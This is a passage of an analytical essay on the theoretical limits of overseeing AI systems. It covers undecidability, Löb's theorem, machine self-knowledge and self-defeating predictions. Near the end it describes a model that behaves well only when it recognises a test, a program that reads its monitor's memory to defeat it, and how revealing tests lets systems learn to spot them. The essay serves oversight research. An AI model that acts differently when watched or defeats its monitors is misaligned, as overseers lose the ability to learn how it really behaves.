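Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that some questions remain undecidable even when they are restricted to finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the connections between them. A first-order sentence makes a claim about these objects using words like "every" and "some", such as "every computer is connected to some other computer". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

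The proof again uses the halting problem. For each program, we can write a first-order sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts, because a finite structure can encode a complete halting run. So the program runs forever exactly when the negation of that sentence is true in every finite structure. If an algorithm could list all sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could confirm that a program runs forever by waiting for the negation to appear on the list. Since we can confirm that a program halts by running it, we could then decide the halting problem.

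Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an overseer could, in principle, verify a safety property for one fixed finite structure. But a system that modifies itself might next take on any finite configuration, so Gumbau Mezquita requires a guarantee that covers all of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, however, concerns structures with no upper limit on their size. If a system's owners can limit its memory, it has only finitely many configurations, and whether the property holds for all of them is decidable.

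The paper also claims that no checker of a fixed finite environment can be fast, error-free and complete. The claim depends on P ≠ PSPACE, a widely believed but unproved conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it rules out checkers whose running time is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. It does not rule out everything faster than exponential time, as Gumbau Mezquita states.

### Safety after self-modification

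Gumbau Mezquita's other main result concerns a rule that turns each program into a modified successor. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem, because whether the two match is a non-trivial semantic property of the first program.

The paper then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule turns every program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. Every successor is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

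Gumbau Mezquita also infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. A system that keeps rewriting itself is a counterexample if every version must send its outputs through the same filter, which the system cannot alter. If the filter blocks numbers above 100, no version will ever output one, however much its other behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid the theorem by restricting how a system may modify itself, but says that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. If a filter can enforce the safety property, however, the restriction need not exclude any safe behaviour.

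### Guardrails and unverifiable truths

Chatbot companies use guardrails, including rules and programs that block unacceptable prompts. Vassilev argues that for any checker of such prompts, there is a truth it cannot verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The first claim applies Chaitin's theorem. The unverifiable truths are statements that no program shorter than a certain length outputs a particular prompt.

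The conclusion does not follow, because a guardrail needs to establish that a prompt is unacceptable, not the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A checker can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing anything about that program. In the extreme case, a guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through, although Chaitin's theorem applies to its checker too.

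Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts, but the proof has a gap. It must show that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify. In one of its two cases, short programs output all the unacceptable prompts, which makes the statement false, yet Vassilev treats the checker's failure to verify it as enough. The successful attacks Vassilev cites are better evidence that current guardrails are weak, and the paper's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules does not depend on its theorems.

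### Is alignment unsolvable?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more broadly that no one can solve alignment once and for all. The argument draws partly on earlier results about computation. According to one of these, verifying certain alignment properties is undecidable for AI architectures that can run any program. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

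Given this concession, undecidability supports only the claim that no general procedure can certify every system. A developer who wants to certify one system needs a proof for that system, and the theorems do not rule one out. Großmann's stronger conclusion has to rest on the paper's other arguments, such as that human values conflict and change, and that developers train AI systems on imperfect measures of what people want.

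Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that it is undecidable, at runtime, whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about predicting whether a program will ever cause harm if someone runs it. A monitor that assesses each proposed action before the system carries it out has a different task, which it may be able to do without predicting what the program will do later.

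## What a machine can know about its own code and its own reliability

The halting theorem and Gödel's theorem can be proved with self-defeating programs that operate on their own code. A sentence about knowledge can refer to itself in a similar way, which limits what an overseer can know about its own reliability.

### The knower paradox

Let N be the sentence "the overseer does not know N".

1. Suppose the overseer knows N.
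2. By factivity, N is true, so the overseer does not know N. This contradicts step 1.
3. So the overseer does not know N.
4. This is exactly what N states, so we have proved N.
5. The overseer can follow the proof, so it knows N. This contradicts step 3.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument, the knower paradox, in 1960. Thomas Bradwardine had discussed a version of it in the fourteenth century.

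Up to step 4, N resembles a Church–Fitch conjunction in being a truth that the overseer does not know. The contradiction comes from step 5, which needs more than factivity. The proof of N uses the premise "if the overseer knows N, then N is true", so the overseer can follow the proof only if it knows this premise. The paradox therefore depends on three principles: the overseer's knowledge is factive, the overseer knows that its knowledge is factive, and the overseer knows what follows from what it knows.

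Alexander's *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) recommends giving up the principle that the overseer knows its own factivity. This principle is easy to miss because many logics of knowledge have a rule, called necessitation, that the knower knows whatever we can prove. If factivity is one of our axioms, the rule implies that the knower knows it. But the overseer can use our proof only if it also has our axioms. Alexander and Pedersen's *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) studies a variant of the paradox with the sentence "this sentence is known to be false" and proves that the contradiction disappears if the overseer's knowledge is factive but the overseer does not know that it is.

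Under this solution, N is true but the overseer does not know it. A second overseer can know N, just as overseer B could know what A had missed.

### The diagonal lemma

We cannot avoid the paradox by banning phrases such as "this sentence", because arithmetic can do without them. Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. The diagonal lemma says that for any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence S such that arithmetic proves:

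S if and only if F(⌜S⌝), where ⌜S⌝ is the code number of S.

To construct S, let D(x) be the formula "if we take the formula with code number x and put the number x in place of its variable, the code number of the result has property F". Let d be the code number of D(x), and let S be D(d). Putting d into formula number d gives S itself, so S states that its own code number has property F.

The lemma gives us N if F(x) means "the overseer does not know the sentence with code number x". *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* (Chow, 1998), a survey, compares Kaplan and Montague's theorem to Alfred Tarski's result that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

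### Knowledge as an operator

This use of the lemma treats knowledge as a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences. Most logics of knowledge instead treat it as an operator, which attaches to a statement as "not" does. We can then write Kp but not K(x), where x stands for any code number, so the diagonal lemma does not give us N.

N cannot exist in the partition model either. Suppose some event E were the same as the event that the overseer does not know E. If the overseer knew E in some state, E would be true there by factivity, so the overseer would not know it. So the overseer does not know E in any state, which makes E true in every state. This is a contradiction, because in a partition model the overseer knows every event that is true in every state.

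Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, objects that people can think about self-referential sentences, so a logic of human knowledge should include them. He shows that adding them to the standard logics makes the knower know everything, including contradictions. To support including them, he notes that logicians already use a self-referential idea, common knowledge, which they can express as "p, and everybody knows this sentence". However, partition models contain events of that kind without contradiction, and the contradiction here comes from the "not" in N.

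Philosophers also disagree about how well operators protect against paradox. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, argues that a similar paradox arises for necessity even if it is an operator. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, keeps a knowledge predicate and avoids the contradiction by using a separate truth predicate to express factivity.

The choice matters less for a machine that knows its own code, because it can replace "I know p" with "program e outputs p", where e is that code. This is a statement of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to it.

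### Certifying one's own proofs

Suppose a machine accepts only what it can prove in a consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic. Write □p for "F proves p", ¬ for "not", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A computer can check proofs, so □p is a statement about numbers that F itself can express. Two theorems limit what F can prove about its own proofs:

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F does not prove ¬□⊥. In words, F cannot prove that it is consistent.
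- Löb's theorem: if F proves □p → p, then F proves p. F can prove this too, in the form □(□p → p) → □p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It seems safe to say that if our system proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if the system could prove that if-then statement, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

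The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that F proves "L if and only if (□L → p)".
2. If F proves L, then by line 1 it proves □L → p. It also proves □L, by checking its proof of L. So it proves p. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so F proves □L → □p.
3. Suppose F proves □p → p. Then by line 2 it proves □L → p.
4. So by line 1 F proves L.
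5. By checking that proof, F proves □L.
6. By lines 3 and 5, F proves p.

The second incompleteness theorem follows if we let p be ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so if F proved that it was consistent, it would also prove a contradiction.

The machine can still check any particular proof. Once it has proved p, it can also prove □p → p, since an implication follows from its conclusion. But it cannot prove □p → p for any statement p that it cannot prove, so it cannot prove in advance that all its future theorems are true. A stronger system can prove that F is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Even if F could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust F, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one.

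Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can establish its own consistency in another sense. He describes a program that takes any number n and constructs a proof that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. However, a crude program can construct such proofs even for an inconsistent system. If n does not encode such a derivation, the program writes out the check as a proof. If n does encode one, the program uses the contradiction to prove that it doesn't, since anything follows from a contradiction.

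Artemov's program is more sophisticated. He replies to a similar objection that the informal argument is what convinces us, and that formalising it only shows that it needs no principles from outside the system. This may reassure a mathematician, but it does not help the machine prove □p → p for a statement p that it cannot prove.

The same difficulty arises if a machine wants to approve a successor that also relies on proofs in F. It would need to know in advance that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies how to verify an agent's proposed modifications, cites work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) and Soares and Fallenstein (2015) on when an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. A machine might instead approve a successor that uses a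 weaker system, but then each generation's system would be weaker than the last.

Real machines can search only for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to such limited searches, so limiting proof length does not by itself remove the obstacle. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is an open problem how much longer the proof of p may have to be than the proof of □p → p.

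### Factivity or code, but not both

William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that a factive machine cannot know both that it is factive and what its own code is. Alexander gives a simpler proof in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*. He treats a machine as a program that lists the sentences it knows, in the language of arithmetic with an added operator for "I know". The machine meets these conditions:

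- It knows every tautology and the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
- If it knows p and knows "if p then q", it knows q.
- It knows that it meets the conditions above.
- It is factive, so every sentence it lists is true.

To know its own code, the machine must know, for some particular program e, that it knows exactly the sentences that e lists. To know that it is factive, it must know every instance of "if I know p, then p". Suppose it knows both. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence s equivalent to "e never lists s".

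| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s is true if and only if program e never lists s | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | The machine knows s if and only if program e lists s | The machine's code is e |
| 3 | The machine knows s if and only if s is false | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | s is true | If s were false, the machine would know it by line 3, and s would be true by factivity |
| 5 | The machine knows s | It knows every premise used to reach line 4, and it knows what follows from them |
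| 6 | s is false | Lines 3 and 5 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Only line 5 uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity. Without that knowledge, the argument stops at line 4. We then know that s is true, but the machine does not.

Alexander then constructs a machine for each half. The one that knows it is factive takes the conditions above and the axioms of arithmetic as its axioms, and lists everything that follows from them. Factivity is one of the conditions, so the list includes every instance of "if I know p, then p". To show that the list contains only truths, he first reads "the machine knows p" as "p follows from the axioms, and p is true". Factivity then holds by definition, and he checks that the other axioms are true as well. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, so the words "and p is true" are redundant, and the machine knows exactly what follows from the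 axioms, which a program can list.

To construct a machine that knows its own code, Alexander removes factivity, the principle that whatever the machine knows is true, from the axioms and adds "I know exactly the sentences that program e lists". For each e, some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. Kleene's recursion theorem, which makes it possible to write a program that uses its own code, guarantees that for some e this program lists the same sentences as program e. For that e, the added axiom is true, and so are the others, so the machine is factive but does not know that it is.

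Neither machine knows that the program it actually runs lists only truths. No factive machine of this kind can know that, even if it does not realise that the program is its own. Suppose its code is e, and let s be the sentence "program e does not list s". If the machine knows "if program e lists s, then s is true", it can work out that s is true, because if s were false, program e would list s, and s would then be true. The machine therefore knows s, so program e lists s, which makes s false.

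### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine that knows it is factive could also know that it has a code, meaning a program that lists its knowledge, without knowing which program that is. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Alexander's *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a weaker version by more elementary methods.

Telling Carlson's machine its code would not give it both kinds of knowledge. If it added the code to what it knows, it would become a different machine with a different code. Its designers could anticipate this and supply the new machine's code, but by Reinhardt's theorem the new machine would violate one of the conditions, for instance by listing something false.

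### Testing the assumptions

The proof needs only a short chain of reasoning, so it matters less than it might seem that real machines do not know everything that follows from what they know. But a machine that never completes that chain can avoid the proof's conclusion. The recursion theorem lets us write a program e that lists just three sentences: "s if and only if program e never lists s", "I know s if and only if program e lists s", and "if I know s, then s". All three are true, because e does not list s. The machine knows everything it needs to prove s, but if it ever listed s, then s would be false.

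A time limit can also let a machine truthfully list a sentence about its own output. For the sentence "program e does not list this sentence within its first million steps", the machine can wait until the million steps are over, check that it has not listed the sentence, and then list it. Overseer A likewise had to wait until Tuesday to learn what it had not known on Monday.

The diagonal lemma requires arithmetic. A machine with a very simple language may be unable to express s, but an overseer that can reason about programs in general has enough arithmetic to express it.

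Perfect factivity is the least realistic assumption, but dropping it does not make full self-trust possible. Alexander's 2012 paper describes a theorem that Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 about a reasoner whose beliefs may be false. Suppose the reasoner knows arithmetic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. If it also accepts every instance of "if I believe p, then p", it believes everything.

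A machine can accept that whatever anyone knows is true and still be unable to establish that everything its program lists is knowledge. I think these two claims are confused in the objection that a machine must know that its knowledge is factive because truth is part of the meaning of "know". The machine may have good evidence for the second claim, such as a long record without errors. Alexander cites a similar distinction by Gödel, on which an argument from outside mathematics might convince mathematicians that mathematics is sound.

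### Self-trust with probabilities

A reasoner that assigns probabilities can trust itself without claiming to be infallible, but some assumptions about its certainty lead to contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a sentence that amounts to "the reasoner is not certain of this sentence". Suppose that whenever the reasoner is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. If it were certain of this sentence, it would also be certain that the sentence was false. So it is not certain of the sentence, and we have proved the sentence true. If the reasoner is also certain of whatever we can prove, it must be certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction.

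*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. Roughly, by the paper's self-trust theorem, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 70 per cent, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 70 per cent. The approximation improves over time, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is good on any particular day.

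The rule cannot be exact, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the exact version "false and undesirable". It fails for the sentence "tomorrow the reasoner will give this sentence a probability of at most 50 per cent". If the reasoner supposes that tomorrow's probability will be above 50 per cent, it should conclude that the sentence is false, not that it is probably true. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the reasoner refer to its later probabilities only with limited precision, so that a value just above 50 per cent counts only partly as above it.

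*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that Löb's theorem may also not apply to a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that would estimate quantities from arguments that are weaker than proofs. This is speculative because nobody yet has a clear picture of how such an estimator would work.

### An overseer that checks its own copy

Suppose a company has a machine overseer, A, that meets Alexander's conditions. The company runs an exact copy, B, on another computer, gives A the code, and asks whether everything B reports is true. The answer is inferred from the theorems and is not a published result about this arrangement.

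If A is factive, it cannot know that everything B reports is true, because B runs the same code as A, and no factive machine of this kind can know that the program it runs lists only truths. This holds whether or not A is told that B is a copy. If A did certify B, A would then derive that s is true and list it. B would do the same, which would make s false, and the certificate would therefore be false too.

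A can still check B's reports one at a time. It can also establish facts about B that do not depend on whether all the reports are true, such as the fact that a filter blocks every output above 100. It may also be able to certify a weaker version of B. For example, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any given finite set of its own axioms.

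The company could instead use a stronger overseer, C. Alexander's *Self-referential theories* (2020) proves that there are families of machines in which each machine knows the codes of all the others and knows that those below it are factive. C could therefore know that B is factive, but not that C itself is. This result requires a ranking that does not descend endlessly. If it does, such families can exist only if the machines don't know some basic facts about infinite orderings.

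Two overseers that list only true sentences cannot each know the other's code and also know that everything the other lists is true. Suppose A and C did. A could run C's program and see it list "if A's program lists s, then s is true", where s is the sentence "A's program never lists s". Since A trusts C, A would then know this about its own program, which is impossible for a machine that lists only true sentences.

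Current AI systems make mistakes and miss many consequences of what they know, so these theorems are not the main reason to doubt a copy's approval. A more ordinary reason is that a copy is likely to share the original's faults. A stronger overseer may find some of those faults, but the company then needs a reason to trust that overseer, and eventually that reason has to come from something other than another overseer's proof.

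## Predicting a system that reacts to the prediction

Imagine a box with a red light and a green light. An overseer types in a prediction of which light the box will flash, and a minute later the box flashes the other one. Every prediction the overseer types will be wrong, although the box would be easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a device like this to examine a puzzle that philosophers have debated since the 1960s.

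The overseer can still know what the box will do. Suppose the overseer decides to type "green", but first writes "red" on a note and seals it in an envelope. The box then flashes red, as the note predicted. The overseer knew this would happen because it knew the box's rule and what it was about to type. If it had instead typed its prediction, "red", the note would have been wrong.

The box is deterministic, but any prediction it reads will be wrong because neither input matches the output it produces. Studying the box more closely would not help, because the overseer already knows the whole rule. More computing time would not help either, because the box reads the prediction before it acts. The self-defeating program in the halting proof uses the same construction.

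This paradox refutes the claim that someone inside a deterministic world could correctly announce everything that will happen there. Takács argues in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that it refutes scientific determinism. But determinism usually means only that the past and the laws of nature fix the future. The box is compatible with that, since an ordinary deterministic computer program could control its lights.

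### When the system can work out the prediction

A system may not need to read a prediction if it can work out what the prediction will be. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that even a secret prediction is then impossible. He imagined an avoider, a person or a computer that wants above all to falsify any prediction of its choice. The avoider has all the information that the predictor has, and enough time to work out what follows from it before choosing. If the choice is between left and right, the argument runs as follows:

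1. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that the avoider will choose left.
2. The predictor is rational, so it predicts left.
3. The avoider has the same information, so it works out that the predictor has predicted left.
4. The avoider therefore chooses right, which contradicts step 1.

The same argument works with "left" and "right" swapped. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

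The predictor can't succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider can work out the reversal too. However many times the predictor revises its prediction, the avoider defeats the final one.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computing time against each other. The argument needs both to finish, because a predictor that runs out of time fails only by being too slow, and an avoider that runs out of time doesn't discover what to avoid. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

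The premise can easily be false. Suppose the predictor has to simulate the avoider, which takes more steps than the avoider itself carries out, and the avoider has to duplicate the prediction, which takes more steps than the predictor carries out. They can't both finish, because each would have carried out more steps than the other. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never obtains the prediction, so the predictor succeeds. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

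Lewis and Richardson accept that, without the premise, every predictor still has some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict. The halting theorem likewise does not provide a single program that every algorithm gets wrong.

Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider has no time limit and waits until it has duplicated the prediction. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have no time limit either. If the Compatibility Premise is false, both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not grant is possible even in principle.

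None of this helps an overseer who has to type a prediction into the box. As Ismael points out, calculation speed does not matter if the predictor has to reveal its answer before the device acts.

Scriven's conclusion about the information is also too strong. If the past determines the avoider's choice, complete information about the past and the laws of nature implies that choice, even if no one works it out in time. A predictor with this information would know the choice implicitly but might be unable to make that knowledge explicit. Scriven allows that a determined choice can be explained afterwards.

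### True for the observer, wrong for the person to accept

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, Donald MacKay, a British scientist who wrote about the brain and free will, considered someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer knows the complete state of her brain and everything that could influence it. If her brain is deterministic, the observer could in principle predict her choice correctly, as long as he didn't tell her the prediction. If he showed it to her, reading it would change the brain state he had used to make it.

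Suppose an observer silently predicts that a woman will choose porridge, and she does. The prediction was correct, but she would have been wrong to believe it before she chose, because reading and believing it would have led her to choose prunes. Once she has eaten the porridge, she can accept the prediction too, because she can no longer make it false.

The prediction about breakfast resembles a Church–Fitch conjunction about one person, which others can know but that person cannot. Unlike the conjunction, the prediction does not mention anyone's knowledge. The person cannot know it because believing it would cause her to act differently.

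*Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) describes this problem in terms of "unconditional assent". Anyone who accepts an astronomer's theory and data is logically committed to the date they imply for the next eclipse. A prediction of someone's choice may commit onlookers in this way without committing the person choosing. MacKay goes further and claims that some statements about the choice have one truth value for that person and another for the onlookers.

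Scriven thinks we can recognise this limit without denying that there is a single true account, and he seems right. "She will choose porridge if nobody shows her a prediction" can be true for everyone. She can accept it and still choose prunes after reading a prediction, because it covers only the case where nobody shows her one.

MacKay also argues that the observer could not correct his prediction for the effect of showing it to her, because he would have to allow for that effect, then for the effect of allowing for it, and so on without end. But if she would choose porridge whatever she read, the observer could show her the prediction and it would still come true, even though she could have defied it. A series of corrections can also settle on an answer when people do react.

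### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a public forecast can be correct even if people change their behaviour because of it. Suppose a pollster forecasts the share of voters who will support a proposal. If the pollster announces a share of x, the actual share will be 0.8 − 0.5x, because some supporters stay at home when the proposal looks safe. The pollster can try out forecasts on paper before announcing one:

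| Forecast | Share that would result |
|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.550 | 0.525 |

Each row starts from the result of the row above. As MacKay thought, these corrections never end, but each forecast is half as far from the correct one as the forecast before it. The pollster can also find the correct forecast directly by solving x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the pollster announces this share, the actual share will match it.

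A self-consistent forecast like this exists whenever the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast and both are shares between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Since the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

This guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster has to know how people will respond in order to find it. Scriven adds that the voters generally lack this information. A voter who had it could spoil a forecast of the exact number of votes by voting the other way, though one vote will rarely affect a forecast to the nearest percentage point.

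If the response is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Scriven gives the example of supporters who desert a candidate once a forecast shows he will win. Suppose he gets 55 per cent of the vote if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 45 per cent if it is higher. Then every forecast is wrong. If so few supporters desert him that he still gets 52 per cent, a forecast of 52 per cent is correct.

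Scriven claims that the problem also arises when a forecast of victory attracts opponents to the winning side. But suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 55 per cent if it is higher. Then forecasts of 45 and 55 per cent would both be correct, so the pollster can't choose between them on that basis, and whichever one the pollster announces decides who wins.

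The box can flash only green or red, but a box that chose at random could flash green with an intermediate probability. Suppose the overseer announces a probability x that the light will be green, and the box then flashes green with probability 1 − x. An announced probability of 50 per cent is correct. If the box instead flashes green whenever x is 50 per cent or less, and red otherwise, no announced probability is correct.

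### A question that no device can answer about itself

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature at one moment, and could analyse them all, would know the whole future. The contrarian box is a problem for such an intellect if it is part of the world and has to announce its predictions. Ismael gives another reason why an intellect within the world could not know everything in advance. However many past events it knew about, one body it had not noticed could change what happens next. To be certain of the future, it would also have to know that its list of events was complete, just as the auditor would have to know that there was no eleventh account.

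The physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that applies even if nobody announces anything. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he introduced what he calls inference devices, to describe what observing, predicting and remembering have in common. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reviews the theory. It starts with a set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device consists of two functions on this set:

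- The setup function gives the state in which the device starts, which normally includes the question it is considering.
- The conclusion function gives the device's answer, "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device infers a quantity if, for every value that the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question of whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that setup. For example, Wolpert describes a universe with only three possible histories. Here the quantity is the colour of a lamp:

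| History | Setup | Device's answer | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | red |
| b | 2 | no | red |
| c | 1 | no | green |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "is the lamp red?", since the device answers "yes" in history a and "no" in history c. Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "is the lamp green?", since it occurs only in history b. So the device infers the lamp's colour. This definition is generous, because it credits the device even for answers that are right by accident. A device that fails this standard would also fail any stricter one.

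Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's own answer in each history.

1. Suppose the device infers this quantity. Then some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "is the quantity 'yes'?"
2. Consider any history with that setup. If the device answers "yes", the quantity is "no", so the answer is wrong.
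3. If the device answers "no", the quantity is "yes", so the answer is wrong again.
4. So no setup guarantees a correct answer, and the device does not infer the quantity.

The proof does not depend on the laws of physics or on how fast the device can compute. Adding more devices does not help, because together they count as one device with a single final answer, and the theorem applies to that answer.

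### Two devices that try to infer each other

A second device may be able to infer the opposite of the first one's answer. But Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot each infer the other's answer, provided that they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Call the devices Bob and Alice:

1. Suppose each infers the other's answer. Then some setup guarantees that Bob correctly answers "is Alice's answer 'yes'?" With this setup, Bob's answer is always the same as Alice's.
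2. Some setup also guarantees that Alice correctly answers "is Bob's answer 'no'?" With this setup, Alice's answer is always the opposite of Bob's.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, their answers would have to be the same and also different, which is impossible.

Wolpert's theorem implies that in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer the answers of all the others. Two factive machines that know each other's code also cannot certify each other, but that result depends on arithmetic and on what the machines can prove, while Wolpert's theorem needs only the definition of a device.

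### Does anyone need the missing fact?

One might object that nobody wants to know the opposite of a device's own answer. Wolpert himself describes some of the proofs as almost trivial. If an overseer can infer everything about a bridge but not whether its own screen is about to show "no", that gap doesn't matter to the bridge's users.

Wolpert's result on pairs of devices is a partial answer, because it adds a class of quantities that a device cannot infer. If two devices are distinguishable and the second can infer the first's answers, then the first cannot infer the second's. An overseer might well want to know what another overseer will conclude.

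A second reply is that the missing quantity can be a fact about the system. Suppose an engineer turns a valve into a contrarian box by connecting it to a monitor so that the valve will be open at noon if and only if the monitor answers "no" at 11 o'clock. "Will the valve be open at noon?" is an ordinary question about a valve, but no setup guarantees that the monitor answers it correctly.

The objection therefore succeeds when a system's behaviour does not depend on the overseer's conclusions. Ismael notes that forecasters can almost entirely ignore their own influence when they predict how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand. Their influence matters in elections and stock markets, where people act on predictions. Wolpert's theorem guarantees that every device has a blind spot, but to find out whether that blind spot contains anything useful, we have to examine how the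 overseer and the system are connected.

### Measuring a system from inside

Wolpert's theorems concern answers to questions. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (Breuer, 1995) concerns measuring states, and proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they are deterministic or partly random.

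According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), which restates the theorem, an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer's own state is the same in both. In the classical case, this is because the observer's record of any measurement is part of its own present state. If two possible states of the system differ only outside the observer, the observer has the same record in both, so it cannot tell which is actual.

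The theorem requires at least two possible states that differ only outside the observer. However much memory the observer has, two such states exist if something outside can change before the observer's record does, as with the monitoring software that copies the rest of its computer.

The theorem still allows an observer to know a great deal. The observer can learn what the rest of the system was like a second ago. It can also distinguish safe states from dangerous ones if no safe state leaves it with the same record as a dangerous one. The theorem allows an observer outside the system to measure all of it, but as *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out, that second observer then faces the same problem about itself.

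### When a system can see the evaluation

What an overseer can know or truthfully announce about a contrarian system depends on how much of the evaluation the system can see. If the system reads only what the overseer announces, the overseer can know what the system will do but cannot announce it truthfully. If the system can read the overseer's memory, the overseer cannot reach a true conclusion even privately. This might happen if monitoring software runs on the same computer as the program it monitors. If the monitor concludes that the program will delete a file, the program keeps it, and if the monitor concludes that the program will keep the file, the program deletes it. The monitor therefore never knows which will happen. An overseer on another computer, whose memory the program cannot read, may know whether the program will delete the file.

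An overseer can still know many facts about a system that reads everything. The monitor can know that the program's rule is to do the opposite of whatever the monitor concludes. If a filter prevents the program from deleting certain files, the monitor can also know that those files are safe, because the program cannot make that conclusion false. If the system's response to a forecast is continuous and the overseer understands it, the overseer can announce a forecast that remains correct after the system reacts to it.

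A system that can recognise a test can spoil an evaluation without reading any prediction. Suppose a frozen AI model refuses a harmful request when the prompt looks like a test and complies when it does not. An overseer that uses an obvious test will see the model refuse, but a model that always refuses would give the same result, so the overseer does not learn what the model does in ordinary use. If the test prompt is identical to one that a customer might send, and the answer depends only on the prompt, the overseer learns what answer the customer would have received. Researchers have to measure how often current models recognise tests.

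Hiding a prediction may not be enough if the system can reconstruct it from public information. Then the overseer also has to hide some of its data or methods, or finish its calculation before the system can duplicate it. The overseer's actions can also reveal its prediction. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to insure a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another accident, drives more carefully, and doesn't have one. The agent's prediction turns out false, although perhaps the driver would have had an accident if the agent had insured him.

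Scriven advises a predictor with secret information not to use it until there is a great deal to gain, because the avoider can learn from each use. The same applies to an overseer with a hidden test. If the overseer publishes the test, or acts on the results in a way that reveals what it tested, later systems may be able to recognise the test, and the overseer will need a new one.

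## Facts that are decidable but too costly to compute

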